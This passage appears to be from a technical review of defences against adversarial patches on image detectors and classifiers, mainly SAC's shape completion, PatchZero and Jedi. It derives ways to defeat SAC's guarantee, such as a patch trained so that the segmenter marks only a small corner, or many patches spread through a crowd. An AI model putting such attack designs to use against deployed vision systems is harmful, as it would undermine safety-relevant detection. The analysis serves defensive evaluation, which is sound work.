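The attacks considered so far leave most of the scene or the person uncovered. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*, studied the effect of covering more. They began with feature norm clipping (FNC), a defence that limits unusually large values inside the detector and has no segmenter. The side of their standard patch was 20% of the diagonal of the person's bounding box. In a box 100 pixels wide and 240 high, the patch is 52 pixels wide and covers 11% of the box. Enlarging it 1.5 times makes it 78 pixels wide and increases the coverage to 25%.

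In the FNC experiments, the patch's resolution stayed at 300×300 throughout, so the attacker always had the same number of values to optimise. At the standard size, the detector with FNC scored above 53 AP against every patch tested, compared with 37.30 for the undefended detector. At 1.5 times that size, a patch optimised against FNC removed the defence's advantage completely. Patches made without knowledge of FNC hid just as much of each person but left AP above 60 even when enlarged, so the extra area mattered because it helped the attacker defeat the defence, not because it hid more of each person. SAC's COCO results show no such trend between 75 and 125 pixels, where adapting the attack lowered SAC's score by 1.0 to 2.1 points at every size, but nobody has published the same experiment for SAC with patches scaled up on people.

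Zhang and colleagues tested SAC on adversarial clothing, a shirt and trousers covered in an optimised pattern. On computer-rendered people, SAC raised person AP from 0.03 to 0.43 with the Faster R-CNN detector. With a second detector, FCOS, AP was 0.05 without SAC and 0.04 with it, so SAC failed there even though the attacker had not optimised the pattern against it.

It is unclear from these scores whether SAC missed the clothing or blacked out so much of it that there was no person left to detect. On clothing with a random, harmless texture, SAC reduced Faster R-CNN's AP from 88.52 to 48.46, so it can evidently mark a large area of clothing. But when actors wore printed adversarial clothes, the attack success rate was the same with SAC as without it for all four sets, ranging from 68% to 96%. SAC most likely marked little or nothing in those photographs.

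Zhang and colleagues present the clothing as a natural way of enlarging a patch, but it also changes the patch's appearance. Their optimisation included a smoothness term, which probably made the pattern less like SAC's training patches. The clothing test is strong evidence that SAC does not protect against this attack, but weaker evidence that it fails because the pattern covers a large area.

### Several patches in one image

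Zheng and colleagues tested SAC with one, two and three T-SEA patches on two detectors that both score about 97 on clean images. The table shows person AP.

| Number of patches | YOLOv3, undefended | YOLOv3 with SAC | Faster R-CNN, undefended | Faster R-CNN with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.20 | 61.92 | 43.67 | 67.35 |
| 2 | 29.83 | 58.51 | 41.04 | 65.62 |
| 3 | 27.14 | 57.33 | 36.52 | 61.39 |

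As the number of patches rises from one to three, SAC's score on YOLOv3 falls by 4.6 points and the undefended score falls by 5.1, so SAC's benefit stays at about 30 points. On Faster R-CNN, it stays at about 24. PAD, NAPGuard and a third defence, NutNet, lose between 4 and 6 points on YOLOv3 over the same range, which also suggests that extra patches strengthen the attack but are not especially hard for SAC to handle. This is expected, because SAC's segmenter classifies individual pixels.

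SAC recovers less than half of the lost AP even with one patch, so the number of patches is not its main weakness against T-SEA. The absolute scores may not match those in APDE's main comparison, because Zheng and colleagues ran this test under tighter limits that allowed them to include certified defences. They do not say whether the extra patches were on the same person or different people. The scores also do not show how much the completion step, which assumes a single patch, contributed when there were two or three.

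## How does shape completion turn a partial detection into a full mask?

When an adaptive attack hides part of a patch from the segmenter, SAC's shape completion fills in the missing part by assuming that the patch is a square. Once the square's size is known, the detected part limits where the rest can be, and SAC blacks out everywhere it could be.

### Covering every square that fits

Let P be the segmenter's output after thresholding, with a 1 at every marked pixel, and let M be the true patch mask, an s×s square. The Hamming distance d(P, M) is the number of pixels where the two differ, so it counts both the patch pixels the segmenter missed and the harmless pixels it marked. Liu and colleagues divide this distance by the patch's area, s². If the segmenter marked nothing outside the patch, the ratio is the fraction of the patch it missed.

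The algorithm checks every s×s square Q in the image and accepts those for which

d(P, Q) / s² ≤ γ

where γ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. The completed mask is the union of all the accepted squares.

If P is within γ of the true patch M, the completed mask is certain to cover the whole patch, because M is one of the s×s squares that pass the test and are included in the union.

No smaller mask gives the same guarantee. Each pixel of the completed mask belongs to at least one accepted square Q. The segmenter's output is within γ of Q, so Q could be the true patch, in which case a mask that left out that pixel would leave part of the patch exposed.

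This argument applies to rules that use only P. A rule that also used the image might be able to exclude some of the squares, but it would need a second way of recognising patches, which an attacker could also target. Jedi, another defence in APDE, completes its masks without an explicit rule about shape. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, Jedi identifies regions with high entropy, meaning unusually varied pixel values, and extends them with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct images. No comparable proof applies to learned steps like this.

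SAC's guarantee covers only the mask, not the detector's final output, and it depends on the segmenter. If an attack makes the segmenter mark nothing, the ratio for the true patch is 1. Setting γ to 1 would not help, because every square in the image would then pass the test and the whole image would turn black. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this dependence for image classifiers by using a fixed set of masks that covers a rectangular patch of known size wherever it lies. However, the classifier has to run once for each mask.

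### Checking every position quickly

Let |P| be the number of marked pixels in the whole image, and let o be the number of them inside a square Q. Then Q contains s² − o unmarked pixels, and |P| − o marked pixels lie outside it. Adding these gives

d(P, Q) = |P| + s² − 2o

For a given size, only the overlap o changes from one position to the next. The test therefore amounts to a minimum overlap:

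o ≥ ( |P| + (1 − γ)s² ) / 2

Because γ is below 1, an accepted square must contain more than half of all the pixels the segmenter marked in the image. Stray marks far from the patch raise |P|, which makes the test harder to pass.

Counting the overlaps directly would be slow. A 100×100 square has 160,801 possible positions in a 500×500 image, and counting 10,000 pixels at each would take about 1.6 billion steps. Liu and colleagues use cumulative sums instead. They build a table S in which S(i, j) is the number of marked pixels in the first i rows and first j columns. Filling the table takes one pass down the columns and one along the rows. For a square whose top-left pixel is (i, j), the overlap is then

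o = S(i+s−1, j+s−1) − S(i−1, j+s−1) − S(i+s−1, j−1) + S(i−1, j−1)

The first term is the number of marked pixels in the rectangle from the top-left corner of the image to the bottom-right corner of the square. The next two terms subtract the counts for the part above the square and the part to its left. These parts overlap, so the last term adds back the count for the overlap, which was subtracted twice. This takes four look-ups for a square of any size.

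The algorithm marks the top-left corner of each accepted square with a 1 in a second grid. A pixel (i, j) lies in an accepted square exactly when the s×s block whose bottom-right corner is (i, j) contains a 1 in this grid, because only squares that start in that block reach the pixel. A cumulative sum over the second grid lets the algorithm check this with another four look-ups per pixel. This is faster than drawing the accepted squares one by one, since thousands of them may overlap.

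The total time is proportional to the number of pixels in the image. In APDE, the full SAC defence took 44 milliseconds per image, the shortest time of the nine defences in the main comparison.

### An example with a strip

Suppose the patch is 100×100 pixels and the segmenter finds a strip 70 pixels wide and 100 high, marking nothing outside the patch. It has missed 3,000 of the patch's 10,000 pixels, so the ratio for the true patch is 0.3.

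With γ = 0.3, the minimum overlap is (7,000 + 7,000) / 2 = 7,000 pixels, so an accepted square must contain the entire strip. The square is exactly as tall as the strip, which fixes its vertical position. Its extra 30 pixels of width can fall on either side of the strip or be split between both, which gives 31 possible squares. Together they cover an area 130 pixels wide and 100 high, which includes the whole patch and 3,000 clean pixels.

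The guarantee requires masking those clean pixels too. If the strip is the left part of the patch, the missing columns are on its right, but the segmenter would produce the same output for a patch that extended to the left.

How much of the surrounding scene the completed mask covers depends on where the missed pixels are. If the same 3,000 pixels formed a hole in the middle of the patch, the marked pixels would still touch all four sides, so only one 100×100 square would contain them all and the completed mask would match the patch exactly. An attack that hides a band along one edge therefore makes the defence mask more of the scene than one that hides the same number of pixels in the interior.

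### Unknown sizes and the search for γ

If the defender doesn't know the patch's size, SAC runs the test for each size on a list and takes the union of the results. The proof still holds if the true size is on the list, because SAC still tests the true patch's square. The argument that no smaller mask would do also still holds. The tolerance grows with the area of the square. At γ = 0.37, a 25×25 square may differ from P by up to 231 pixels and a 125×125 square by up to 5,781.

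Choosing γ is harder, because if it is too low, no square passes and the defence does nothing, while if it is too high, the mask spreads well beyond the patch. Even when the segmenter marks a 100×100 patch perfectly, squares shifted by up to five pixels pass at γ = 0.1, and squares shifted by up to twenty pass at γ = 0.4. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore increases the mask from about 12,000 pixels to nearly 19,000.

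Liu and colleagues therefore search for γ separately in each image. In round t they set

γₜ = 1 − 0.9 × 0.7^(t−1)

which gives 0.10, 0.37, 0.56, 0.69 and so on, up to 0.994 in round 15. The search stops at the first round in which any square of any listed size passes. If all 15 rounds produce nothing, SAC treats the image as free of patches.

For the 70×100 strip, no square passes in the first round. In the second round, where γ = 0.37, only 100×100 squares pass. The mask covers the whole patch, but it grows to about 14,900 pixels because γ is slightly higher than the 0.3 needed.

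The last rounds need very few marked pixels. In round 15, a 2×2 block is enough for every 25×25 square containing it to pass, and together those squares cover a 48×48 area, or about 2,300 pixels. This could badly damage clean images if the segmenter often made small mistakes, but SAC's unchanged clean scores suggest that it does not.

### How stopping early can void the guarantee

The proof assumes a fixed γ, but the search uses the first γ that produces a mask. The squares that pass at that γ might not include the true patch.

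Suppose the segmenter finds only a 75×75 corner of a 100×100 patch. Because 75 is on the list of sizes, a 75×75 square placed exactly over the marked corner has a distance of zero, so it passes in round 1 and the search ends. The true patch, with a ratio of 0.44, would not have passed until round 3, where γ is 0.56. Squares shifted by up to three pixels also pass in round 1 and add a thin margin. About 3,900 of the patch's 10,000 pixels remain exposed, in an L-shaped band along two sides.

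The failure is worse when the segmenter finds a smaller fragment. If it finds a 50×50 corner, a 50×50 square fits immediately, leaving about 7,300 pixels exposed. The same can happen with any two sizes on the list. Both cases are deductions from the published algorithm, not reported test results.

The flaw comes from combining early stopping with several sizes. If the segmenter marks only patch pixels and the fragment fits inside a square of side r, that square has a ratio of 1 − |P|/r². Smaller squares have lower ratios, so the search favours the smallest listed square that can hold the fragment. The 70×100 strip avoided this because it was too tall for a 75×75 square.

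If the patch has a single known size and the segmenter marks nothing outside it, the search can stop at the first round that produces a mask and still cover the true patch. All squares containing the detected fragment have the same ratio, the lowest possible, and the true patch is one of these squares, so the first mask must include it. This holds even if the segmenter finds only 62 of the patch's 10,000 pixels, although the mask would then cover a large area.

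For the full algorithm, the guarantee holds only up to the first value of γ, 0.10. If the ratio for the true patch is 0.10 or less, the patch passes in round 1 and the mask includes it. Above 0.10, another square may pass first. For example, if the segmenter marks a 100×100 square six columns to the left of the true patch, the ratio for the true patch is 0.12. The squares that pass in round 1 extend at most five columns further to the right than the marked square, so the last column of the patch stays exposed. One column is unlikely to matter, but it shows the guarantee fails soon after 0.10. The SAC abstract guarantees complete removal if the segmenter's output is within "a certain Hamming distance" of the true mask, and for a 100×100 patch that distance is 1,000 pixels.

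Starting the search at γ = 0.40 instead of 0.10 would have extended the guarantee to patches with up to 40% of their pixels missing, though not to the 75×75 corner, which has a ratio of 0.44. The change might have lowered mAP only slightly. Liu and colleagues chose their settings by trying 48 combinations on 200 xView images under adaptive attack, and one combination differed from the published settings only in starting at 0.40. Its mAP averaged 17.9 over the three patch sizes, compared with 18.2 for the published settings, and both scored 23.0 on clean images. With only 200 images, that difference could easily be noise.

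The similar scores also suggest that stopping in round 1 with too small a mask was not a major problem in these tests. If it had been, the higher starting point should have improved the scores by producing wider masks. This evidence is weak because wider masks also hide more of the scene, and the two effects could cancel out. The failures that Liu and colleagues illustrate also don't include any partly covered patches.

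Other patches may behave differently. Zheng and colleagues observed that SAC tends to draw small masks within the patch, which is what early stopping would produce. But small masks could also result from the segmenter marking only a few pixels, and APDE's images often contain several patches of unlisted sizes. Saving the value of γ at which each search stopped would help distinguish these explanations.

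### How much completion adds

Liu and colleagues measured how much each part of SAC contributed by running an ablation, which adds or removes one component at a time. They ran a new adaptive attack with square patches against each version. The table shows how much mAP each step added, starting from the undefended detector.

| Dataset and patch width | First-stage segmenter | Self adversarial training | Shape completion |
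|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 75 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 2.1 |
| COCO, 100 | 4.3 | 21.8 | 3.5 |
| COCO, 125 | 3.2 | 23.5 | 2.6 |
| xView, 50 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| xView, 75 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| xView, 100 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 6.7 |

On COCO, completion adds far less than self adversarial training, but on xView it adds at least as much at every width. On xView, completion also recovers 56% to 58% of the mAP that the segmenter alone fails to recover, compared with 21% to 41% on COCO. This is probably because the xView segmenter leaves more of each patch unmarked, so completion has more to fill in. Black squares may also do more harm on COCO, where the detector more often misidentifies them as objects.

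Much of this gain probably comes from images the guarantee doesn't cover. Two of the 48 combinations tried the same five values of γ up to 0.41, where one stopped and the other continued for ten more rounds, up to 0.79. The longer search raised mAP by 3.1 to 3.7 points, depending on patch size. The extra rounds could help only on images where no square had passed by γ = 0.41, which means the segmenter's output differed from the true patch by more than 41% of the patch's area. Some of the gain comes from blacking out anything at all, because a search that ends without a mask discards the segmenter's output. Liu and colleagues also optimised the attack separately for each combination, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Still, it suggests that completion often helps when the segmenter's output is far too poor for the guarantee to apply.

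In the ablation, part of completion's apparent benefit could come from a weaker attack instead of a better mask, because completion adds steps that give PGD no useful gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this problem in 2018 as obfuscated gradients.

Liu and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on the completion step. The strongest used straight-through estimators at the thresholds and treated the search for γ as having no gradient. The second also approximated the gradient of the search. Its results were within about one mAP point of the first attack's at the published settings, but it was weaker at most other settings. The third replaced one threshold with a smooth approximation and was weaker by 1.1 to 2.7 points at the published settings.

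The adaptive patches had noise spread across the whole square without shape completion and more structured noise with it, which Liu and colleagues interpret as an attempt to fool the completion step. But none of the three attacks was designed to leave a fragment visible that matched a smaller listed size. An attacker could do this by training the patch so that the segmenter marks a 50×50 corner and misses the rest, while optimising the pixels outside the corner to disrupt the detector. The reported gains from completion were not measured against this kind of attack.

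## What happens to shape completion when its assumptions are wrong?

SAC's completion step assumes a single square patch whose width is on a list. For patches of unknown shape, Liu and colleagues black out every pixel marked by either the segmenter or the completion step. If P is the segmenter's mask and C is the completed mask, the final mask is

M̂ = P ∪ C

When the true patch is not one of the squares that the algorithm tests, SAC is no longer guaranteed to cover the whole patch. However, it still keeps everything the segmenter found, because its final mask is the union of the segmenter's mask and the completed one. This matters most when no square passes in any of the 15 rounds of the search. Without the union, SAC would then treat the image as free of patches and black out nothing, even if the segmenter had outlined a patch perfectly.

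### Which patches a square can match

The test for accepting an s×s square can be rearranged as

2o − |P| ≥ (1 − γ)s²

The left side is the number of marked pixels inside the square (o) minus the number outside (|P| − o). As the search raises γ from 0.10 to 0.994, the right side falls from 90% of the square's area to 0.6%. It never reaches zero, so the left side must be positive, which requires more than half of the marked pixels to be inside the square. If no listed square can hold that many, completion adds nothing, however long the search runs.

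The table shows the results of this test for patches that the segmenter has marked perfectly. It uses the COCO list, whose largest width is 125 pixels. The results are deduced from the published formula, not taken from reported tests.

| Patch | Width of best square | Marked pixels inside minus outside | First round in which a square passes | Final mask, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of 10,000 pixels | 100 | 8,200 | 2 | 20,400 |
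| 90×90 square | 100 | 8,100 | 2 | 16,700 |
| 150×150 square | 125 | 8,750 | 3 | 26,800 |
| 200×50 rectangle | 125 | 2,500 | 6 | 40,400 |
| 400×25 strip | 125 | −3,750 | Never | 10,000 |
| 200×200 square | 125 | −8,750 | Never | 40,000 |
| Two 100×100 squares, far apart | 100 | 0 | Never | 20,000 |

Completion works fairly well on the circle. A 100×100 square centred on it leaves out about 900 of the circle's pixels and includes about 900 clean ones, so the Hamming distance is about 0.18 of the square's area. Even if the segmenter misses up to about 1,900 of the circle's pixels and marks nothing else, the centred square, which covers 91% of the circle, still passes at round 2's γ of 0.37. However, the final mask is about twice the size of the patch.

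The result is worse for the 200×50 rectangle. A 125×125 square can cover only 125 of its 200 columns, so no square passes until round 6. By then the tolerance is so loose that the square can lie anywhere along the rectangle and extend up to 75 pixels above or below it. The final mask is four times the size of the patch and covers 16% of a 500×500 image, although the segmenter had already found every patch pixel. With the xView list, the largest square is 100 pixels wide and can cover exactly half of the rectangle, so no square passes and the mask stays accurate. SAC's good scores on rectangles suggest that its developers tested less elongated ones, or that the excess mask fell mostly on background.

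To pass the test, a strip narrower than the square must be shorter than twice the square's width, or 250 pixels for COCO. When a square patch's width a is larger than the listed width s, the best position for the listed square is entirely inside the patch, and the test becomes a² ≤ (1 + γ)s². The widest square patch that can pass is therefore about 1.41 times as wide as the largest listed square, which is 176 pixels for COCO and 141 for xView.

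### When the segmenter misses part of the patch

If the segmenter marks the strip or the 200×200 square perfectly, a failure in shape completion doesn't harm SAC's result. The failure matters when an attack has hidden part of the patch from the segmenter, because completion is the only step designed to recover the hidden part.

Even a square that passes may recover too little. Suppose the segmenter misses a band 25 pixels wide along one side of a 150×150 patch, marking an area 125 pixels wide and 150 high. Squares of 125×125 pass in round 2, but they can extend at most ten pixels into the missing band, so about 2,250 adversarial pixels remain exposed. If 150 had been on the list, a 150×150 square would have passed in the same round and covered the whole patch.

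When an image contains two patches, completion can enlarge the mask around the one already found and leave the other partly exposed. Suppose both patches are 100×100, and the segmenter finds all of one but only 4,000 pixels of the other. A square over the fully detected patch has 6,000 more marked pixels inside than outside, so it passes in round 3. Completion then adds a margin around that patch, while 6,000 pixels of the other stay exposed. With three or more patches far apart, a square can pass only if the segmenter has marked more pixels in one patch than in all the others combined. An attacker who puts a patch on every person in a crowd would therefore usually disable completion, even unintentionally.

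An obvious remedy is to split the segmenter's mask into connected regions and complete each one separately. Liu and colleagues do not describe this step, and it would lose information when the segmenter detects one patch as separate pieces. For example, two narrow strips at opposite edges of a patch together show where it lies, but each strip alone could belong to many different squares.

### Evidence from SAC and PatchZero with the same segmenter

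Liu and colleagues' ablation measured what shape completion adds, but only on square patches. Their test of other shapes always included completion. No published experiment seems to compare results with and without completion on non-square patches while keeping everything else the same, so how much completion remedies partial detection has not been measured separately on the patches that violate its main assumption.

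*Embodied Active Defense* (2024) comes closest to testing this. It compares its own defence, which moves the camera to collect other views of the scene, with SAC and PatchZero. SAC and PatchZero used the same trained segmenter, so the main difference between them is that SAC completes the mask and PatchZero does not. A test on computer-generated images of cars used the segmenter released with SAC. The table gives the YOLOv5 detector's mAP for patches of equal area, averaged over three attack algorithms. On images without patches, mAP was 63.4 with either defence or with no defence.

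| Patch shape | No defence | PatchZero, without completion | SAC, with completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 49.5 | 50.6 | 48.8 |
| Ellipse | 56.4 | 57.0 | 52.5 |
| Diamond | 59.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 |

PatchZero beat SAC in all nine combinations of shape and attack, by 0.6 to 5.3 points. On ellipses and diamonds, SAC did worse than no defence. The segmenter cannot have found much of these patches, since PatchZero gained about a point at most. SAC probably lost points because the segmenter marked a few pixels and completion expanded them into a large black area over the car. SAC's clean score did not fall, so the damage occurred only when a patch was present.

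The mask's fill colour could also have contributed, because SAC normally uses black and PatchZero uses the dataset's average colour. It probably wasn't the main cause, since Zheng and colleagues compared fills across nine defences and found that black worked better than grey but that fill colour had a small effect overall.

The harm from a large mask is clearer in face recognition. *Embodied Active Defense* tested eyeglass-shaped patches covering 8% of the image, again with a shared segmenter. One version of the segmenter was trained on random noise and another on adversarial patches. The attacker tried either to avoid recognition (dodging) or to pass as a chosen person (impersonation). The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better for the defence.

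| Goal | Segmenter's training patches | MIM attack, PatchZero | MIM attack, SAC | Adaptive attack, PatchZero | Adaptive attack, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging | Random noise | 6.9 | 73.5 | 88.9 | 65.2 |
| Dodging | Adversarial | 6.1 | 78.8 | 69.4 | 85.0 |
| Impersonation | Random noise | 4.1 | 6.1 | 89.8 | 48.0 |
| Impersonation | Adversarial | 3.1 | 3.2 | 61.0 | 51.7 |

Against the MIM attack, completion made dodging more than ten times as successful but had little effect on impersonation. Completion tends to turn the glasses into a larger square that hides the eyes and nose, so the system can no longer recognise the wearer. This is what a dodging attacker wants, but an impersonator gains nothing from it because the system still has to match the face to the chosen person.

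Completion helped in three of the four comparisons under adaptive attack. The largest benefit was against impersonation with the noise-trained segmenter, where it cut the attack's success rate from 89.8% to 48.0%. So completion can be useful against an attack designed to evade the segmenter, even when the patch is not square. As in the ablation on square patches, some of that benefit may come from a weaker attack. Each test used only 100 pairs of faces, so the gap between 61.0% and 51.7% could easily be noise.

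Completion also magnified false alarms. With no defence, the system was 88.86% accurate on clean faces. The segmenter trained on adversarial patches lowered this to 85.85% without completion and to 80.55% with it. In *False Positives Matter*, Jing, Wang and colleagues criticise evaluations of patch removal for overlooking such damage to harmless parts of an image.

The damage depends on what is near the patch. In simulated street scenes from the same work, the patches were on billboards rather than on the objects to be detected. There, SAC and PatchZero scored within 0.4 mAP points of each other, and both improved on the undefended detector by at most 2.7 points.

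### Other ways to fill a partial mask

To recover missed pixels, PatchZero dilates the mask, widening it by a few pixels in every direction. This assumes that missed pixels lie close to marked ones, but assumes nothing about the shape, size or number of patches. Dilation adds little to an accurate mask. Three extra pixels on every side enlarge a 100×100 mask by 12% and a 400×25 mask by 26%. But if an attack hides a band 30 pixels wide, the same dilation recovers only three pixels of that width.

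That is enough for the errors Xu and colleagues usually saw. On aerial photographs with patches about 77 pixels wide, their segmenter missed 0.2% of patch pixels when the attacker ignored the defence and 1.2% under adaptive attack. At 1.2%, it missed about 70 pixels per patch, less than a quarter of the pixels in a one-pixel outline. Xu and colleagues still list leaking adversarial pixels among PatchZero's common failures, and say that operations such as dilation can reduce this leakage. PatchZero scored well on diamonds, octagons and rectangles with dilation, but they report no run without it, so its contribution is unknown.

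*Jedi* (Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) measures entropy within small windows of the image, then uses a learned completion step. Entropy is zero when a window is all one colour and high when it contains many equally common values. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes how Jedi slides the window across the image to build a heat map, then expands the high-entropy fragments into complete patch regions with a sparse autoencoder, in which only a few internal units are active at once.

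*SpaNN* (2025), a paper on detecting multiple patches, gives pseudocode for Jedi with two thresholds around this step. The first, set using the entropy of clean images, removes low values from the heat map before it enters the autoencoder. The second removes low values from the autoencoder's output, and Jedi then fills the remaining region using the surrounding pixels. The procedure assumes that enough of the patch has high entropy to provide a starting point, and that the autoencoder has learned to extend such fragments correctly. It has no list of widths and no rule that favours a single patch.

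Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi detects 90% of patches on average across several benchmarks, a figure not broken down by shape. In APDE's comparison of shapes, Jedi's person AP was 69.24 on the circular patch and 67.24 on the dog-shaped one, against 62.98 on the square. Its lowest score was 35.24, on the rectangular cloak patch that SAC almost completely missed. Irregular outlines therefore don't seem to be a particular problem for Jedi, although each shape came from a different attack. We also can't infer much about the autoencoder from Jedi's lead over SAC on all these patches, because the two defences already differ in the features they use to find patches. On clean images, Jedi's masks lowered average person AP by almost five points, to 87.86.

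Drawing a box around the patch also fills gaps in a detection, and only requires the detection to locate the patch's outermost edges correctly. NAPGuard's small drop in performance on irregular patches in APDE suggests that this works well for compact shapes. It would work badly for a long, tilted patch, because the box would include too much of the surrounding image. An upright box around a 400×25 strip tilted by 45 degrees covers about 90,000 pixels, nine times the area of the strip.

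Small tiles avoid most of this waste. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) divides the image into 20×20 regions and masks those with a high suspicion score, partly to handle irregular patches. Masking every tile that touches the tilted strip would black out about 22,000 pixels. Masking whole tiles fills gaps smaller than a tile, but it cannot recover larger parts of the patch that received low scores.

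*PAD* (2024) completes a partial detection by using the edges visible in the image. A general-purpose segmentation model, which has no training on adversarial patches, divides the image into regions. PAD then masks each region for which

area(region ∩ heat map) / area(region)

exceeds a threshold, where the heat map marks the places that look suspicious. If the threshold were 0.5 and the heat map covered 60% of a diamond-shaped region, PAD would mask the whole diamond. Suspicious pixels elsewhere do not count against a region, so a second patch cannot block the first as it can in SAC. The method instead depends on the segmentation model outlining the patch as a separate region. If the model merges the patch with the shirt behind it, PAD must either mask both or leave both exposed.

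## Does a segmenter trained on one attack find patches made by another?

A segmenter trained on patches from one attack algorithm seems to find patches from another if both produce conspicuous, noisy textures. It does worse on fainter patches. The highest published scores come from tests in which the new algorithm was closely related to the one used in training.

### DPatch and MIM

Liu and colleagues trained SAC's segmenter on PGD patches and tested the defence against two other attacks, DPatch and MIM. The attacker again optimised each patch against the segmenter and the detector together. The table gives mAP, with SAC's scores under PGD for comparison. On clean images, mAP was 49.0 on COCO and 27.2 on xView.

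| Dataset and patch width | PGD, with SAC | DPatch, undefended | DPatch, with SAC | MIM, undefended | MIM, with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 75 | 43.6 | 33.6 | 45.3 | 20.1 | 42.2 |
| COCO, 100 | 44.0 | 29.1 | 44.1 | 14.2 | 43.5 |
| COCO, 125 | 39.2 | 25.0 | 42.1 | 10.5 | 40.0 |
| xView, 50 | 24.4 | 16.0 | 25.3 | 8.3 | 24.7 |
| xView, 75 | 23.0 | 13.4 | 22.7 | 7.3 | 23.0 |
| xView, 100 | 22.1 | 11.1 | 21.8 | 6.5 | 22.1 |

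SAC scored at least 40.0 on COCO and 21.8 on xView. Its largest loss relative to PGD was 1.4 points, for 75-pixel MIM patches on COCO, which is not much more than the variation between runs. The results were similar when Liu and colleagues put the same segmenter in front of the SSD detector. SAC scored 35.0 to 39.9 against DPatch and MIM, compared with 34.2 to 39.1 against PGD.

However, MIM is almost the same attack as PGD. If P is the patch, L the loss, α the step size and Π the operation that returns pixels to the permitted range, one step of PGD is

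P ← Π[ P + α · sign(∇L) ]

MIM replaces the current gradient with a running total g:

g ← μg + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

P ← Π[ P + α · sign(g) ]

Liu and colleagues set μ to 1, so g is the sum of all the gradients so far, each scaled to the same overall size. This stops a pixel from reversing direction whenever the gradient briefly changes sign, but MIM still tries to increase the same loss as PGD. The two attacks also do nearly equal damage, with the undefended score under MIM within 1.2 points of the score under PGD in every row.

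DPatch also follows the detector's gradient, and Liu and colleagues ran it for the same 200 iterations with a learning rate equal to PGD's step size. It is much weaker than PGD here. With 100-pixel patches on COCO, DPatch lowers the undefended detector's score by 20 points, while PGD lowers it by 35. SAC still scores about 44 against both, so most of the remaining five-point loss probably comes from the black square, not from patch pixels the segmenter missed. With 125-pixel patches, SAC scores 2.9 points higher against DPatch than against PGD, so missed pixels may matter more at that size.

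The attacker's objective can change a patch more than the choice of algorithm does. SAC's first-stage segmenter was trained on PGD patches, but it gave little protection on COCO once PGD also targeted the segmenter. Xu and colleagues ran the same algorithm, masked AutoPGD, with and without PatchZero's segmenter in the objective. When the objective included the segmenter, the patches were more colourful and granular in image classification and more structured in object detection.

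DPatch and MIM therefore differ little from the attack SAC was trained on. The universal patches in APDE differ much more from SAC's training patches, and SAC recovered only about half of the AP lost to them.

### PatchZero trained on one attack and tested on three

Xu and colleagues' test of PatchZero is more informative, because one of its attacks produces noticeably different patches. They trained a separate version of the segmenter on each of three attacks and tested every version on all three. The task was to classify ImageNet photographs in which a patch covered 2% of the image.

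The three attacks are masked versions of PGD, AutoPGD and Carlini-Wagner. PGD raises the loss as far as it can within a pixel budget. AutoPGD does the same, but adjusts the step size automatically and uses a refined loss. Carlini-Wagner instead looks for a small change just enough to cause an error. The table gives classification accuracy in per cent. Accuracy on clean images was 81.62%.

| Segmenter's training attack | Tested on masked PGD | Tested on masked AutoPGD | Tested on masked Carlini-Wagner |
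|---|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD | 81.07 | 80.18 | 71.67 |
| Masked AutoPGD | 81.07 | 81.13 | 66.97 |
| Masked Carlini-Wagner | 80.71 | 80.72 | 77.41 |
| No defence | 14.35 | 9.40 | 49.57 |
| Exact patch mask | 81.42 | 81.34 | 81.37 |

Transfer between the two forms of PGD is nearly perfect, as with SAC and MIM. Transfer from PGD to Carlini-Wagner is much worse. The version trained on AutoPGD scores 81.1 on AutoPGD and 67.0 on Carlini-Wagner. The version trained on Carlini-Wagner scores 80.7 on AutoPGD and 77.4 on Carlini-Wagner.

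The losses from switching attacks, which Xu and colleagues describe as small, are larger than they look in the raw accuracies. Carlini-Wagner is a weak attack that leaves the undefended classifier at 49.57% accuracy, so a defence can recover at most 32 points. The version trained on AutoPGD recovers 55% of those points, the one trained on PGD 69%, and the one trained on Carlini-Wagner 88%. The Carlini-Wagner version also recovers 99% of the accuracy lost to either form of PGD.

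Their explanation is that PGD and AutoPGD patches have high pixel values and stand out more from natural images than Carlini-Wagner patches do. A segmenter that has learned to find subtle patches can then find obvious ones too, but not the reverse. This fits the lopsided results and suggests that a defender who can train on only one attack should choose one whose patches are hard to see.

The PGD and AutoPGD results don't fully fit this explanation. In these ImageNet experiments, masked PGD could change a pixel by up to 1.0 and AutoPGD by only 0.3. If the faintness of the training patches were the only factor, the segmenter trained on AutoPGD should have handled Carlini-Wagner patches better than the one trained on PGD, but it scored almost five points worse. One possible reason is that AutoPGD's larger steps (0.1, compared with 0.01) quickly push most pixels to their limits, which gives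 a harsh texture even when the limit is low. Because the test included only one subtle attack, it's hard to tell whether the subtlety of Carlini-Wagner patches or some other property of them makes the segmenter generalise.

None of these attacks was designed to evade the defence. An adaptive attacker does far better, even with an algorithm the segmenter was trained on. Even after Xu and colleagues also trained PatchZero on adaptive patches, adaptive masked PGD reduced its ImageNet accuracy to 55.46%. They report no adaptive result for Carlini-Wagner, so the cross-attack table shows how well the segmenter copes with unfamiliar patches but gives little evidence about patches that are both unfamiliar and adaptive.

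### Fainter patches

An attacker can also keep the same algorithm but lower the pixel budget, ε. Liu and colleagues tested SAC on xView with budgets from 0.1 to 1, after training its segmenter only on patches with ε = 1. They report that SAC performs worse as ε falls, because the patches become imperceptible, but still improves significantly on the undefended detector. They present the scores only as curves.

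The attack in this test may have been weaker than necessary. It took 200 steps of size ε/200, so a pixel that began at its original value could change by the full ε only if its gradient kept the same sign at every step. At ε = 1, each step was half as large as in the main experiments.

Some of the decline may also come from masking rather than detection, because masking a faint patch removes whatever still showed through it. Liu and colleagues suggest training with smaller values of ε and reconstructing the area under a faint patch instead of masking it.

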